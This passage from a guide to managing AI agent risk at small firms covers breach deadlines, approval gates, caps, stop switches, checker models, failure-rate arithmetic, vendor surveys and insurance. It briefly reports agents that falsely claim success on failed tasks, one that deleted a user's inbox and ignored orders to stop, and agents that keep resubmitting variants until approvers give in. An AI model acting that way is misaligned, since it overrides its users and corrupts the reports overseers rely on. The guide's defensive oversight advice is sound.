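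Sending one person's details to another can count as a personal-data breach even if nobody attacked the firm. Under European and British data protection law, the firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The European Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025, so firms should check which rule is in force. American states have their own laws, most of which apply to narrower kinds of data, such as social security or bank account numbers.

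These rules may not cover an invoice that identifies only a company, but they probably cover one that names a sole trader. If a customer reports the mistake at 4:20 p.m. on Friday, the 72 hours end at 4:20 p.m. on Monday. If an agent thanks the customer and closes the ticket, the whole weekend could pass before anyone at the firm sees the report, and a regulator might not accept the excuse that nobody there knew.

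Mailbox providers can act much sooner than regulators. Google wants senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. Yahoo also uses the 0.3% figure. If all 1,000 people on a list use one provider, one complaint reaches 0.1% and three reach 0.3%. If only 400 of them use Gmail, one complaint from a Gmail user is 0.25% and two are 0.5%.

One complaint is unlikely to ruin a small sender, since a single day's complaint rate on a short list means little. Google also reserves its strictest requirements for firms that send about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A runaway agent could push the shop over that threshold by sending thirteen copies of an email to 400 Gmail addresses in a day, a total of 5,200 messages. Google permanently treats a firm that has crossed the threshold once as a bulk sender. Providers may then send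 the shop's invoices to spam along with its newsletters. Sending campaigns from a separate subdomain gives the invoices some protection, though providers can still connect the subdomain to the main domain.

### Free text, fixed fields and templates

The firm can also limit what the agent writes. With free text, the model composes the whole reply. With fixed fields, the model writes the sentences and an ordinary program fills in the amounts, dates and order details. With templates, the model only chooses which of the firm's approved messages to send.

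| Format | What it prevents | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nothing by itself | Nobody can check the wording in advance |
| Free text with fixed fields | Wrong amounts, dates and order details, if the records are right | Some flexibility, and the sentences around the fields can still contain a promise |
| Template | Invented wording and strangers' messages | Answers to unusual questions, and a personal tone |

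Fixed fields are less safe than they look because the model can still make promises in the text around them. The program may correctly insert a refund of $18.40, and the model may then add "and your next delivery is on us". The shop can reduce this risk by letting the model write only an opening sentence and blocking any figures or web links in it, but a promise that contains neither can still get through.

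Templates would have prevented the invented policy at Cursor, provided nobody had written one about login limits. They would also keep a stranger's text out of the firm's mail, as long as the fields accept only values from the firm's records. But an agent can choose the wrong template, such as "your refund is on its way" for a customer who asked where to send a return. An outdated template puts the same mistake in every email that uses it, so whoever changes a policy has to update the template the same day. Customers with an unusual problem may get a reply that doesn't address it and write again, which annoys them and gives staff a longer thread to read.

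The share of emails that templates can answer depends on the business. My AskAI expects its assistant to resolve 50 to 75% of queries from existing help pages. This is a vendor's estimate, but it suggests that many questions are repetitive. The shop can find its own figure by sorting its last 200 emails by type. Templates suit refunds, cancellations and changes of address, because a wrong word there costs money. Free text is better suited to questions such as which coffee grinder to buy for a small café, provided that the agent has no access to customer records and replies only to the person who asked.

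## Approval, delay and limits: when a person in the loop is a safeguard

An approval gate stops an agent's workflow until a named person allows the next action, such as sending an email, merging code or deleting a file. The gate has to be part of the software because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with the example of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A gate in the software would have blocked every deletion until she approved it.

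### Why approval is supposed to work

The case for approval as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. The approver sees what the agent will do.
2. The approver has the time and knowledge to judge it.
3. The approver refuses if the action is wrong.
4. The system carries out exactly what the approver approved.

If all four hold, no wrong action gets past the gate. If each holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Even a perfect gate can't catch omissions, because an agent that forgets to tell a customer about a cancelled delivery never asks for permission to forget. Each premise can fail for each write action:

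| Premise | Merge | Deployment | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the action | The approver reads the agent's summary but not the changed lines | The screen asks "Deploy release 214?" and doesn't mention that a migration deletes a column | The approver reads the text but not the attachment or the copied-in addresses |
| Can judge it | The approver knows the code but not the accountant's tax rule | Two databases have similar names, and the approver can't tell which is live | The approver knows the returns policy but hasn't looked up the order |
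| Refuses if wrong | The tests passed, so the approver assumes the code is right | The approver wants the outage to end | The approver has already passed 150 good drafts that day |
| Gets what they approved | The agent adds code after the approval | The pipeline makes a new plan that differs from the approved one | The recipient list grows from 40 to 400 before the email goes out |

### Whether the approver sees the action

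*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, a participant ordering a pizza and some side dishes believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. On a harder task, comparing annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer.

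Showing the approver more detail may not help. Participants found the full record of steps long and repetitive, while a summary could hide a mistake in a single step. People found errors faster with a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

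The agent's own report is a poor substitute for seeing the action. In *CURA* (2026), an agent attempted 361 computer tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of those failures and never declared that it had failed.

It is better to have an ordinary program work out the consequences and show them to the approver. Before a migration, the screen could read "deletes one column with 4,212 addresses; last backup 2 a.m.; rollback will not restore it". Before an email, it could show every recipient and the contents of the attachment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer. But a careless promise is harder for a program to detect than the number of addresses affected, so some actions still need a knowledgeable reader.

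### Whether the approver can judge it

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automated checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

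Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of that difference is the time spent making the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven members, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A firm's own developer would know the code and the business better than these participants did, which is a good reason to choose approvers for their knowledge. A developer should approve migrations, and whoever handles returns should approve refund emails, even if the owner holds every password. In a small firm, however, the person with the right knowledge is often the busiest.

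Checking drafts can also take longer than owners expect. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing their own replies. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Medical questions are harder than questions about parcels, but a shop should time both methods before assuming drafts save work.

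### Whether the approver refuses

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These rates prove little on their own, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they do refuse when the question seems worth reading.

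Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with alert fatigue, in which people become less attentive as warnings accumulate.

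Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated checker, so it has an interest in them. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so a developer protecting a real shop would probably be more careful.

Yan found that people with no software background performed much better. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Only 7 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

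The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. These results suggest that approval requests should be few and should describe consequences the approver understands.

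According to Dissanayake and colleagues' summary of older research on automation bias, people tend to defer to automated recommendations instead of looking for their own evidence, and they monitor reliable systems less closely. An approver may therefore become less careful as the agent improves. An attacker can also disguise a harmful action as routine or hide it among dozens of harmless requests.

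The best response is to test whether the approver catches errors. Once a week, the shop can put a deliberately wrong draft in the queue, with sending disabled, and record whether anyone stops it. Staff should know about these tests. A refusal also needs to cover similar requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may keep submitting slight variations until the approver gives in.

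### Whether the system does what the approver approved

Software can almost guarantee that the action carried out is the one a person approved. When someone approves an action, a program can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that depends on the action's exact content. For an email, that includes the text, attachments and recipients. The program recalculates the fingerprint just before sending and refuses to send the email if anything has changed, even a comma. The approval should also expire, perhaps after an hour, because the situation may have changed. For example, the customer may have cancelled the order.

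A "don't ask again" button undermines human approval as a safeguard because a person who approves one action also approves later ones that nobody has seen. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for system commands or used a mode that skips permission checks.

### The arithmetic of approval

If a share *p* of actions is wrong and the approver catches a share *c* of those, then *p*(1 − *c*) of all actions are wrong and still go through. Suppose the support agent writes 200 drafts a day and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. At 20 seconds each, reading all 200 takes 67 minutes. If a hurried reader catches 40% of the mistakes, an average of 2.4 wrong emails a day still go out.

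Now suppose a program holds only the drafts that meet a risk rule, such as mentioning a refund, carrying an attachment or changing an address. Ten drafts a day meet the rule. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take just over three minutes, so the shop has time to spend three minutes on each one and look up the order, which takes half an hour a day in total. Suppose the reader now catches 80% of the mistakes in those ten drafts.

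The result depends on *r*, the share of wrong drafts that the rule picks out, because *p*(1 − *rc*) gets through. If the ten drafts include three of the four wrong ones, 1.6 wrong emails a day go out, a third fewer than before, for less than half the work. If they include only one, 3.2 go out, and the shop would do better to skim everything. With these invented catch rates, the rule lets fewer wrong emails through than skimming everything if it picks out more than half of the wrong drafts.

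The shop can estimate *r* by applying the rule to emails it already knows were wrong. Somebody should also read ten randomly chosen drafts from the other 190 each day to find mistakes the rule doesn't cover.

Automation bias can cancel out the gain from a better agent. Under the same formula, if the agent's error rate falls from 4% to 1% while the reader's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share of drafts that are wrong and pass review stays at 0.8%.

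The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should avoid choosing "ask me" for every action. Yan had another 35 participants write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, though some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. A firm should set the rule to "never" for anything the agent has no reason to do.

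### Delays and caps

A delay lets an action go ahead unless somebody objects. The shop could hold automatic replies for ten minutes, and send a campaign email to 20 customers an hour before the rest. If one of those customers reports that the discount code doesn't work, someone can cancel the remaining emails.

A delay helps only if the mistake can be discovered during it and someone is available to act. Holding an email for ten minutes at 2 a.m., when nobody is working, only makes it late, so a shop might hold overnight refunds until 9 a.m. instead. Login codes can't be delayed at all. Deletions can usually be delayed longest, because keeping a hidden record for a month costs little.

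Caps limit the number or value of actions and don't depend on anyone's judgement. The most a firm can lose is roughly the daily cap times the number of days before somebody notices. With a refund cap of $500 a day, a fault that runs through a three-day weekend can cost up to $1,500. If a shop's busiest day last quarter had six refunds totalling $210, a daily cap of ten refunds and $350 would rarely affect a genuine customer. A firm can also cap deployments, for example at one release an hour.

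However, a cap applies to good and bad refunds alike. During a product recall it would block refunds the shop wants to pay, so somebody needs permission to raise it for the day, and the agent must not have that permission.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check each proposed action and allow or block it, as the model-based approver in Claude Code does. Anthropic shows its checker the user's requests and the agent's tool calls but hides the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the checker to approve an action. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

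As the earlier figures show, the checker did somewhat worse on real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anyone who adjusts a checker faces a trade-off between missing such actions and blocking ordinary ones. A stricter first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as the full process.

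A checker is less useful if it shares a blind spot with the agent or the human approver. If two checkers miss errors independently, *p*(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) gets through. With four wrong drafts a day and two checkers that each catch 80%, about one wrong email goes out a week. If both miss the same drafts, the second checker adds nothing and a wrong email goes out almost every day. For example, if the agent and the checker rely on the same outdated returns page, the checker will approve the agent's wrong refund.

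Anthropic's published figures allow a rough test of this for a model and a person. The checker missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The human testers refused only 6 of these (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the checker blocked (15%). Adding the testers' refusals to the checker's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but the comparison suggests that a command that looks harmless to a model may also look harmless to a person.

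*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that vary a checker's model, evidence and authority to find out which kinds of independence reduce shared failures. Meanwhile, the shop can check the agent with another vendor's model, as it might for code review, and have that model fetch the order record itself instead of relying on the agent's copy.

### A stop switch that works at night

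A stop switch should suspend the agent's credentials, cancel its scheduled runs and hold its outgoing messages. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, as the researcher with the inbox discovered. At least two people should be able to use the switch from a phone, without needing a password that only the owner knows.

The firm should run a drill to measure how long it takes to stop the agent. If it takes 15 minutes from alert to shutdown and the agent can send four emails a minute, 60 emails will go out first. A cap of 20 emails an hour would reduce that to 20. The stop switch would not have helped PocketOS, because nobody can react in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

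Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people don't need to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Relying on intervention suits a developer who is watching the screen, but nobody is watching a support agent that works overnight. Caps on that agent's actions have to limit the damage until an alert wakes somebody.

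### Choosing a safeguard

The choice depends on whether the firm can undo the action quickly and completely, and on how much harm a mistake would do. The owner should estimate the harm if the agent repeated the mistake up to its limit, because an error that does little harm in one email may do much more in a thousand.

| | Low cost, even at the cap | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Let the agent act within a cap, and check a sample each week. Example: correcting spelling on the website | Use automated tests, a second model and a stop switch. Example: releasing a new version that leaves the database unchanged |
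| **Hard to undo** | Use a short delay, a cap and fixed checks. Example: answering a question about a delivery date | Have a named person approve the exact action, then add a delay if possible. Example: emailing the whole customer list |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends matching safeguards to impact, likelihood and reversibility. It suggests approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by several agents and a person when they are high. Anthropic's checker did far better than the testers, but the company still tells users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

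If nobody at the firm can judge an action, an approval gate won't make it safe. The firm should either remove the agent's permission to take that action or pay a contractor to review it.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions may rarely interrupt a coding agent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible. But every email a support agent sends is irreversible, so the shop also needs to sort emails by how much harm a mistake could cause. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* bases his checks on risk. He lets the agent work freely on his own code but reviews what it does when the work affects other teams.

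### Widening autonomy and taking it back

The shop can give its support agent more freedom in four stages:

1. The agent drafts every reply, and a person sends it.
2. The agent answers delivery questions from a template, and a person approves everything else.
3. The agent sends all replies except those that meet the risk rule.
4. The agent also pays refunds of up to $50, within the daily cap.

The owner should decide in advance what the agent must achieve before it is given more freedom, for example four weeks and 500 drafts without a serious mistake. Otherwise the owner may give it more freedom out of habit. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let it run some commands without asking.

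The conditions for withdrawing autonomy should be just as definite. If the agent emails the wrong customer, that type of message could go back to stage one the same day. If the agent gets a new model or tool, it could move back one stage until it passes the shop's tests again. Claude Code withdraws autonomy automatically by going back to asking the user after its checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

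The firm should change the agent's settings after a failure, because the effect of a warning to staff may soon wear off. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

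Withdrawing an agent's autonomy also requires staff who can still do the work. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" observes that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need when it fails. To stay in practice, the employee who used to handle returns could keep answering ten customers a week without the agent's help.

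## Estimating how often a failure will happen and what it will cost

Every safeguard takes time or money, so the owner needs some idea of which failures are common and which are expensive. A small firm has few past failures to base an estimate on. If it deploys ten times a month and one deployment in 500 goes badly wrong, it will wait about four years, on average, for the first bad one. By then it will have changed its model and tools, which makes that failure a poor guide to the next.

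Frequent failures are easier to measure than rare ones. If an agent sends 200 support emails a day, someone can estimate its rate of ordinary mistakes by reading a random 300 from last month. For rare failures, the owner can estimate only a range or an upper limit. Costs are often easier to estimate than frequency, because caps and permissions limit what one failure can do, and a restore drill shows how many hours a recovery takes.

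### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose an agent takes twenty steps to make a release and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the agent will get all twenty steps right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and nearly one release in five will contain a mistake. To get 99% of releases entirely right, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

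Checking greatly reduces the number of bad releases. If a test after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, about 98% of releases come out right. A single test at the end with the same catch rate lets through about as few bad releases, but it sends roughly one release in six back to be redone and comes too late to stop an email the agent sent at step twelve. A check therefore belongs before any step the firm can't undo.

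Errors in one job are often connected. If all twenty steps depend on the same customer record, a wrong record may spoil them all. Twenty steps that each fail in 1% of jobs will spoil between 1% of jobs, if they always fail together, and 20%, if no two ever do, so the 18% figure for independent errors is close to the worst case. Connected errors spoil fewer jobs but do more damage in each. An outdated price list may still spoil every job that day, and a check that uses the same list will miss the errors.

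The calculation also assumes that the 99% figure holds in a real job. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the features that distinguish agents from earlier AI systems, since one wrong result can spoil the steps that follow. But an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake without help. The shop will get a better estimate by counting whole jobs that went right than by multiplying guesses about the steps.

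### What 200 clean emails prove

The shop tests its support agent on 200 emails and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of 200 clean emails in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So at 95% confidence, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean about three bad emails a day for a shop that sends 200 a day.

This shortcut, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a fault. To rule out a rate above one bad email in 1,000, the shop needs 3,000 clean ones. The 500 clean drafts suggested earlier as a condition for giving the agent more freedom still allow a rate of up to 0.6%, or slightly more than one bad email a day. One fault among the 200 would raise the limit from 1.5% to about 2.4%. The count should start again whenever the vendor changes the model, because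 the earlier results came from a different agent.

Two mistakes can make a clean test look better than it is:

- The test may contain too few of the emails that matter. If only five of the 200 concern refunds, five clean answers still allow a fault rate of about 45% on refunds. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few tests, so this figure comes from the full formula.) The shop should test costly requests far more often than they arrive.
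- The reader may miss faults. If a hurried reader catches only 40% of them, 200 emails that look clean allow a true rate of 3.75%.

The rule holds only if the test emails resemble the ones the agent will receive. That is a fair assumption for customers' emails, but an attacker chooses words to make the agent fail. A phrase that misleads the agent might turn up in one ordinary email in a million, yet an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Testing ordinary emails therefore can't set an upper limit on an attacker's success rate, no matter how many the shop tests. For that, the owner needs adversarial tests such as those behind the published injection rates.

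### Scores that bury the worst loss

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for listing how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, with the hardest failures to detect scoring 10 for detectability. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

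Suppose the shop scores two possible agent failures. Deleting the only copy of the customer database gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 2 for detectability because everyone would notice, which gives a risk priority number of 40. Sending a muddled reply that makes a customer write in again gets 4 for each, which gives 64. A team that ranks failures by this number will improve the replies before it sets up a database backup.

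Multiplying the scores is a mistake because they rank failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. A 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a 4, and losing the database might cost twenty thousand times as much as a muddled reply. The detectability score also lowers the priority of any failure that is easy to see, even when seeing it doesn't help. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was easy to see but happened too fast to stop.

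A firm can't rely on somebody else's severity ratings to estimate what a failure will cost it. Syed and colleagues give a critical rating to an agent that sends spam to get more replies, but only a high rating to one that deletes active files because their names contain "old". They call these ratings illustrative judgements, and a firm with a short mailing list and no backups would probably reverse them.

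For attacks, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes scoring the whole path an attacker takes. Severity depends on what the attacker finally achieves, and feasibility on the difficulty of each step, using a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Changing the email address on Alder Café's record looks trivial on its own, but it is serious as the first step towards obtaining Alder's invoices. In the paper's case study of a healthcare assistant, many threats passed through a few shared points, where one defence could block several paths. The full method is too much work for a firm of twelve, and a score for how easy an attack is doesn't show how often anyone will try it. But the owner can still estimate the loss from what the attacker achieves at the end of the path.

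### Expected loss and survivable loss

Expected annual loss is the number of times a failure happens in an average year multiplied by what it costs each time. The figures below are invented. If the shop has no independent backup, losing the database costs it $210,000 in gross profit while it rebuilds and $40,000 in contractors' fees.

| Failure | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected annual loss |
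|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled reply that makes the customer write again | 500 | $12 | $6,000 |
| Invoice sent to the wrong café | 0.2 (once in 5 years) | $4,000 | $800 |
| Customer database deleted | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | $250,000 | $5,000 |

Money is a better measure than scores from 1 to 10, but muddled replies still rank first when failures are ranked by average cost. An average over fifty years is useful to a firm that will last that long. If the shop has $80,000 in cash and credit, it can absorb a year of muddled replies, but one deletion would close it.

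The owner should therefore start with the largest loss the firm could survive. Any failure that could cost more than $80,000 goes to the top of the list, however unlikely it seems, until the firm has reduced either the damage or the agent's power to cause it. The owner can then rank the remaining failures by expected loss. Because an owner can think of many ways to lose $80,000, the threshold works best for losses that the agent's actual permissions allow.

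The owner can also calculate how often a failure must happen for a safeguard to pay for itself. Suppose a nightly copy with another provider costs $600 a year, and four restore drills a year take $720 of staff time. With the copy, a deletion costs the shop $10,000 instead of $250,000. The safeguard saves $240,000 per deletion and costs $1,320 a year, so it pays for itself if a deletion happens more than about once in 180 years. Nobody at the shop knows whether deletions happen once in 20 years or once in 100, but the safeguard pays for itself at either rate.

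### Whose failures the surveys count

Published surveys seem to offer the failure frequencies that a small firm lacks. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covers the British results of a poll for the software company Dataiku, and *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* (Gulf News) covers the worldwide results. Other surveys appear in Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, a press release carried by AAP (2026), SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption* and Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026).

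| Sponsor and source | Who answered | What counted | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, in Stokel-Walker | 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK firms | Production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, in six months | 81% | Debugging tools |
| Dataiku, in Gulf News | Chief information officers in eight countries | Agent broke policy or expectations, with actual impact | 31% | AI management software |
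| Qodo | 500 engineers and leaders at large US firms | AI-related production incident | 89% | Code review tools |
| Salt Labs, in ITPro | More than 380 security and technology staff | Confirmed or suspected unintended agent action, in a year | 49.8% | Security software |
| Rubrik, in AAP | More than 800 respondents | Disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | Data security software |
| CYGNVS and Marsh, in SC Media | More than 9,500 responses | AI-related incident | 89% | Incident response and insurance services |
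| BSI, in Mynavi News | 1,287 business leaders in nine countries | AI failure of any kind, in a year | 75% | Standards and certification |

The shares range from 31% to 98%, largely because the questions differ. BSI counted a chatbot's inappropriate answer as a failure. In the Dataiku poll, another 48% of respondents had caught the agent before it did any harm, so the result could be reported as 31% or 79%, depending on whether near misses count. All the sponsors sell something that a worried manager might buy, which doesn't make the answers false but does give the sponsors a reason to choose a broad definition of failure.

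More than half of the UK chief information officers surveyed reported actual impact, compared with 31% worldwide, but the British figure needs particular care because the sample may be small. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* puts the whole sample at 685 across eight countries. The previous edition, described in Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*, surveyed only 75 people in Britain, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million or the regional equivalent. If this year's British group was about as large, its margin of error is around 11 percentage points. The survey also leaves out firms too small to have a chief information officer, such as one with twelve staff.

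A large company has many more chances to fail than a small one, so Undo's 81% is not a forecast for a firm with two developers. In Dataiku's poll, 67% of respondents estimated that they had more than 50 agents in production. If Undo's figure reflects incidents that occur at random, at a constant rate per software change, a firm that makes a hundredth as many changes would have a less than 2% chance of an incident in six months. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because a small firm may test less and so fail more often per change.

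Respondents may also not know the answer. Decideo reports that 90% of the officers were confident they could see every agent in their organisation, but only 28% systematically measured the performance and business results of all of them. In the Salt Labs survey, 12.5% could consistently trace what an agent had done from start to finish.

Cost figures are scarcer. In BSI's survey, 27% of the firms that had a failure, or about a fifth of all respondents, reported a financial loss. An economic model commissioned by BSI estimates that agent failures put up to 3.6% of revenue at risk, but this is an upper limit for whole markets and isn't suitable for calculating one business's losses from its turnover. ITPro's *One-in-five breaches are now AI-related, IBM warns* puts the average cost of a British data breach at £3.13 million, which is more than many small firms earn in a year.

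The British government's breaches survey includes very small firms. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, 42% of micro businesses had a cyber breach or attack in a year, compared with 69% of large ones. Most incidents cost little. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports that only 5% of businesses said they had lost revenue or share value. But the survey counts breaches and attacks, and its new AI section examines adoption, as techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* explains. It would therefore not include a case where an agent deleted a database by mistake.

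Public incident databases can help an owner list possible failures, but not estimate how likely they are. They collect reports of failures but not the number of agents that worked without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Some entries don't describe a failure at all. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry for a vendor's forecast, which the OECD's monitor classes as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Meanwhile, quiet losses such as denseflux's may never be recorded.

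None of these sources gives a failure rate per merge, deployment or email at small firms, or the typical cost of a failure there. Surveys also can't reach a firm that closed after its agent destroyed something.

### What insurers will pay for

An insurance quote is an outside check on the owner's estimates. If an insurer offers $250,000 of cover for $3,000 a year, it presumably expects to pay out less than $3,000 in an average year, because the premium also has to cover its costs and profit. The owner estimated that losing the database would cost an average of $5,000 a year, so either that estimate is too high or the policy doesn't cover that loss.

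The price of insurance is a weak guide to the risk from agents because insurers have few past claims to learn from, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li adds that agents leave sparse records and don't behave the same way each time. The policy's wording is more informative than its price.

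Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent that deletes data with a valid credential may not count as one. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with the PocketOS deletion for this reason. Some policies also cover "system failure", and whether they pay may depend on how they define that term. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, makes a similar point about harm to others. A victim's cyber policy may well pay when somebody else's agent attacks it, but the firm that ran the agent is less certain to be covered for its liability.

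Experts disagree about how much insurance cover for AI has already gone. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, though some were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Both may be right, because many of the new exclusions are in liability policies, not cyber policies.

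National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists standard exclusions for generative AI that American general liability insurers can now add to their policies. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation. An agent that promises a refund causes none of these, so the exclusions are unlikely to matter much for most support emails. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to a firm that writes software for clients. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one from Hamilton Select that excludes any claim involving the insured firm's use of generative AI. Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion for AI use "by any person or entity", which could extend to a supplier's agent. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer, but a small firm may not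 be able to afford to dispute a denied claim.

New insurance policies are starting to fill gaps in cover for AI. Cowbell will offer AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American firms from 1 January 2027. The policy is meant to pay when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and it may cover misdirected payments and runaway usage charges, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. HSB's product for firms of this size covers lawsuits arising from AI use, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, so it may not pay for the firm's own lost data.

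An insurer may not state publicly which policy applies to an AI failure. In September 2026 AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a defective output that harms a third party. They said each kind involves different policies but did not name the policies, as *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out. The shop can send its broker a written scenario for each write action, such as "our agent deletes the live database using a password we gave it", and ask for a written answer that says which policy applies and cites the clause. It should have its credential list and approval records ready, because Cowbell says its underwriters will assess how closely a firm can observe its agents, how much autonomy they have and how well it governs them.

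## A complete threat model for a twelve-person company

Fernway is an invented company that sells booking software to 700 hair salons for $150 a month each. Its database holds the names, phone numbers and appointments of about 210,000 salon clients, and the software sends them about 8,000 reminders a day. The firm has $120,000 in cash and credit, so a larger loss would close it. The staff are the founder, a lead developer, a second developer, a support lead with two colleagues, a bookkeeper, and five people in sales and training. An outside contractor looks after laptops and passwords.

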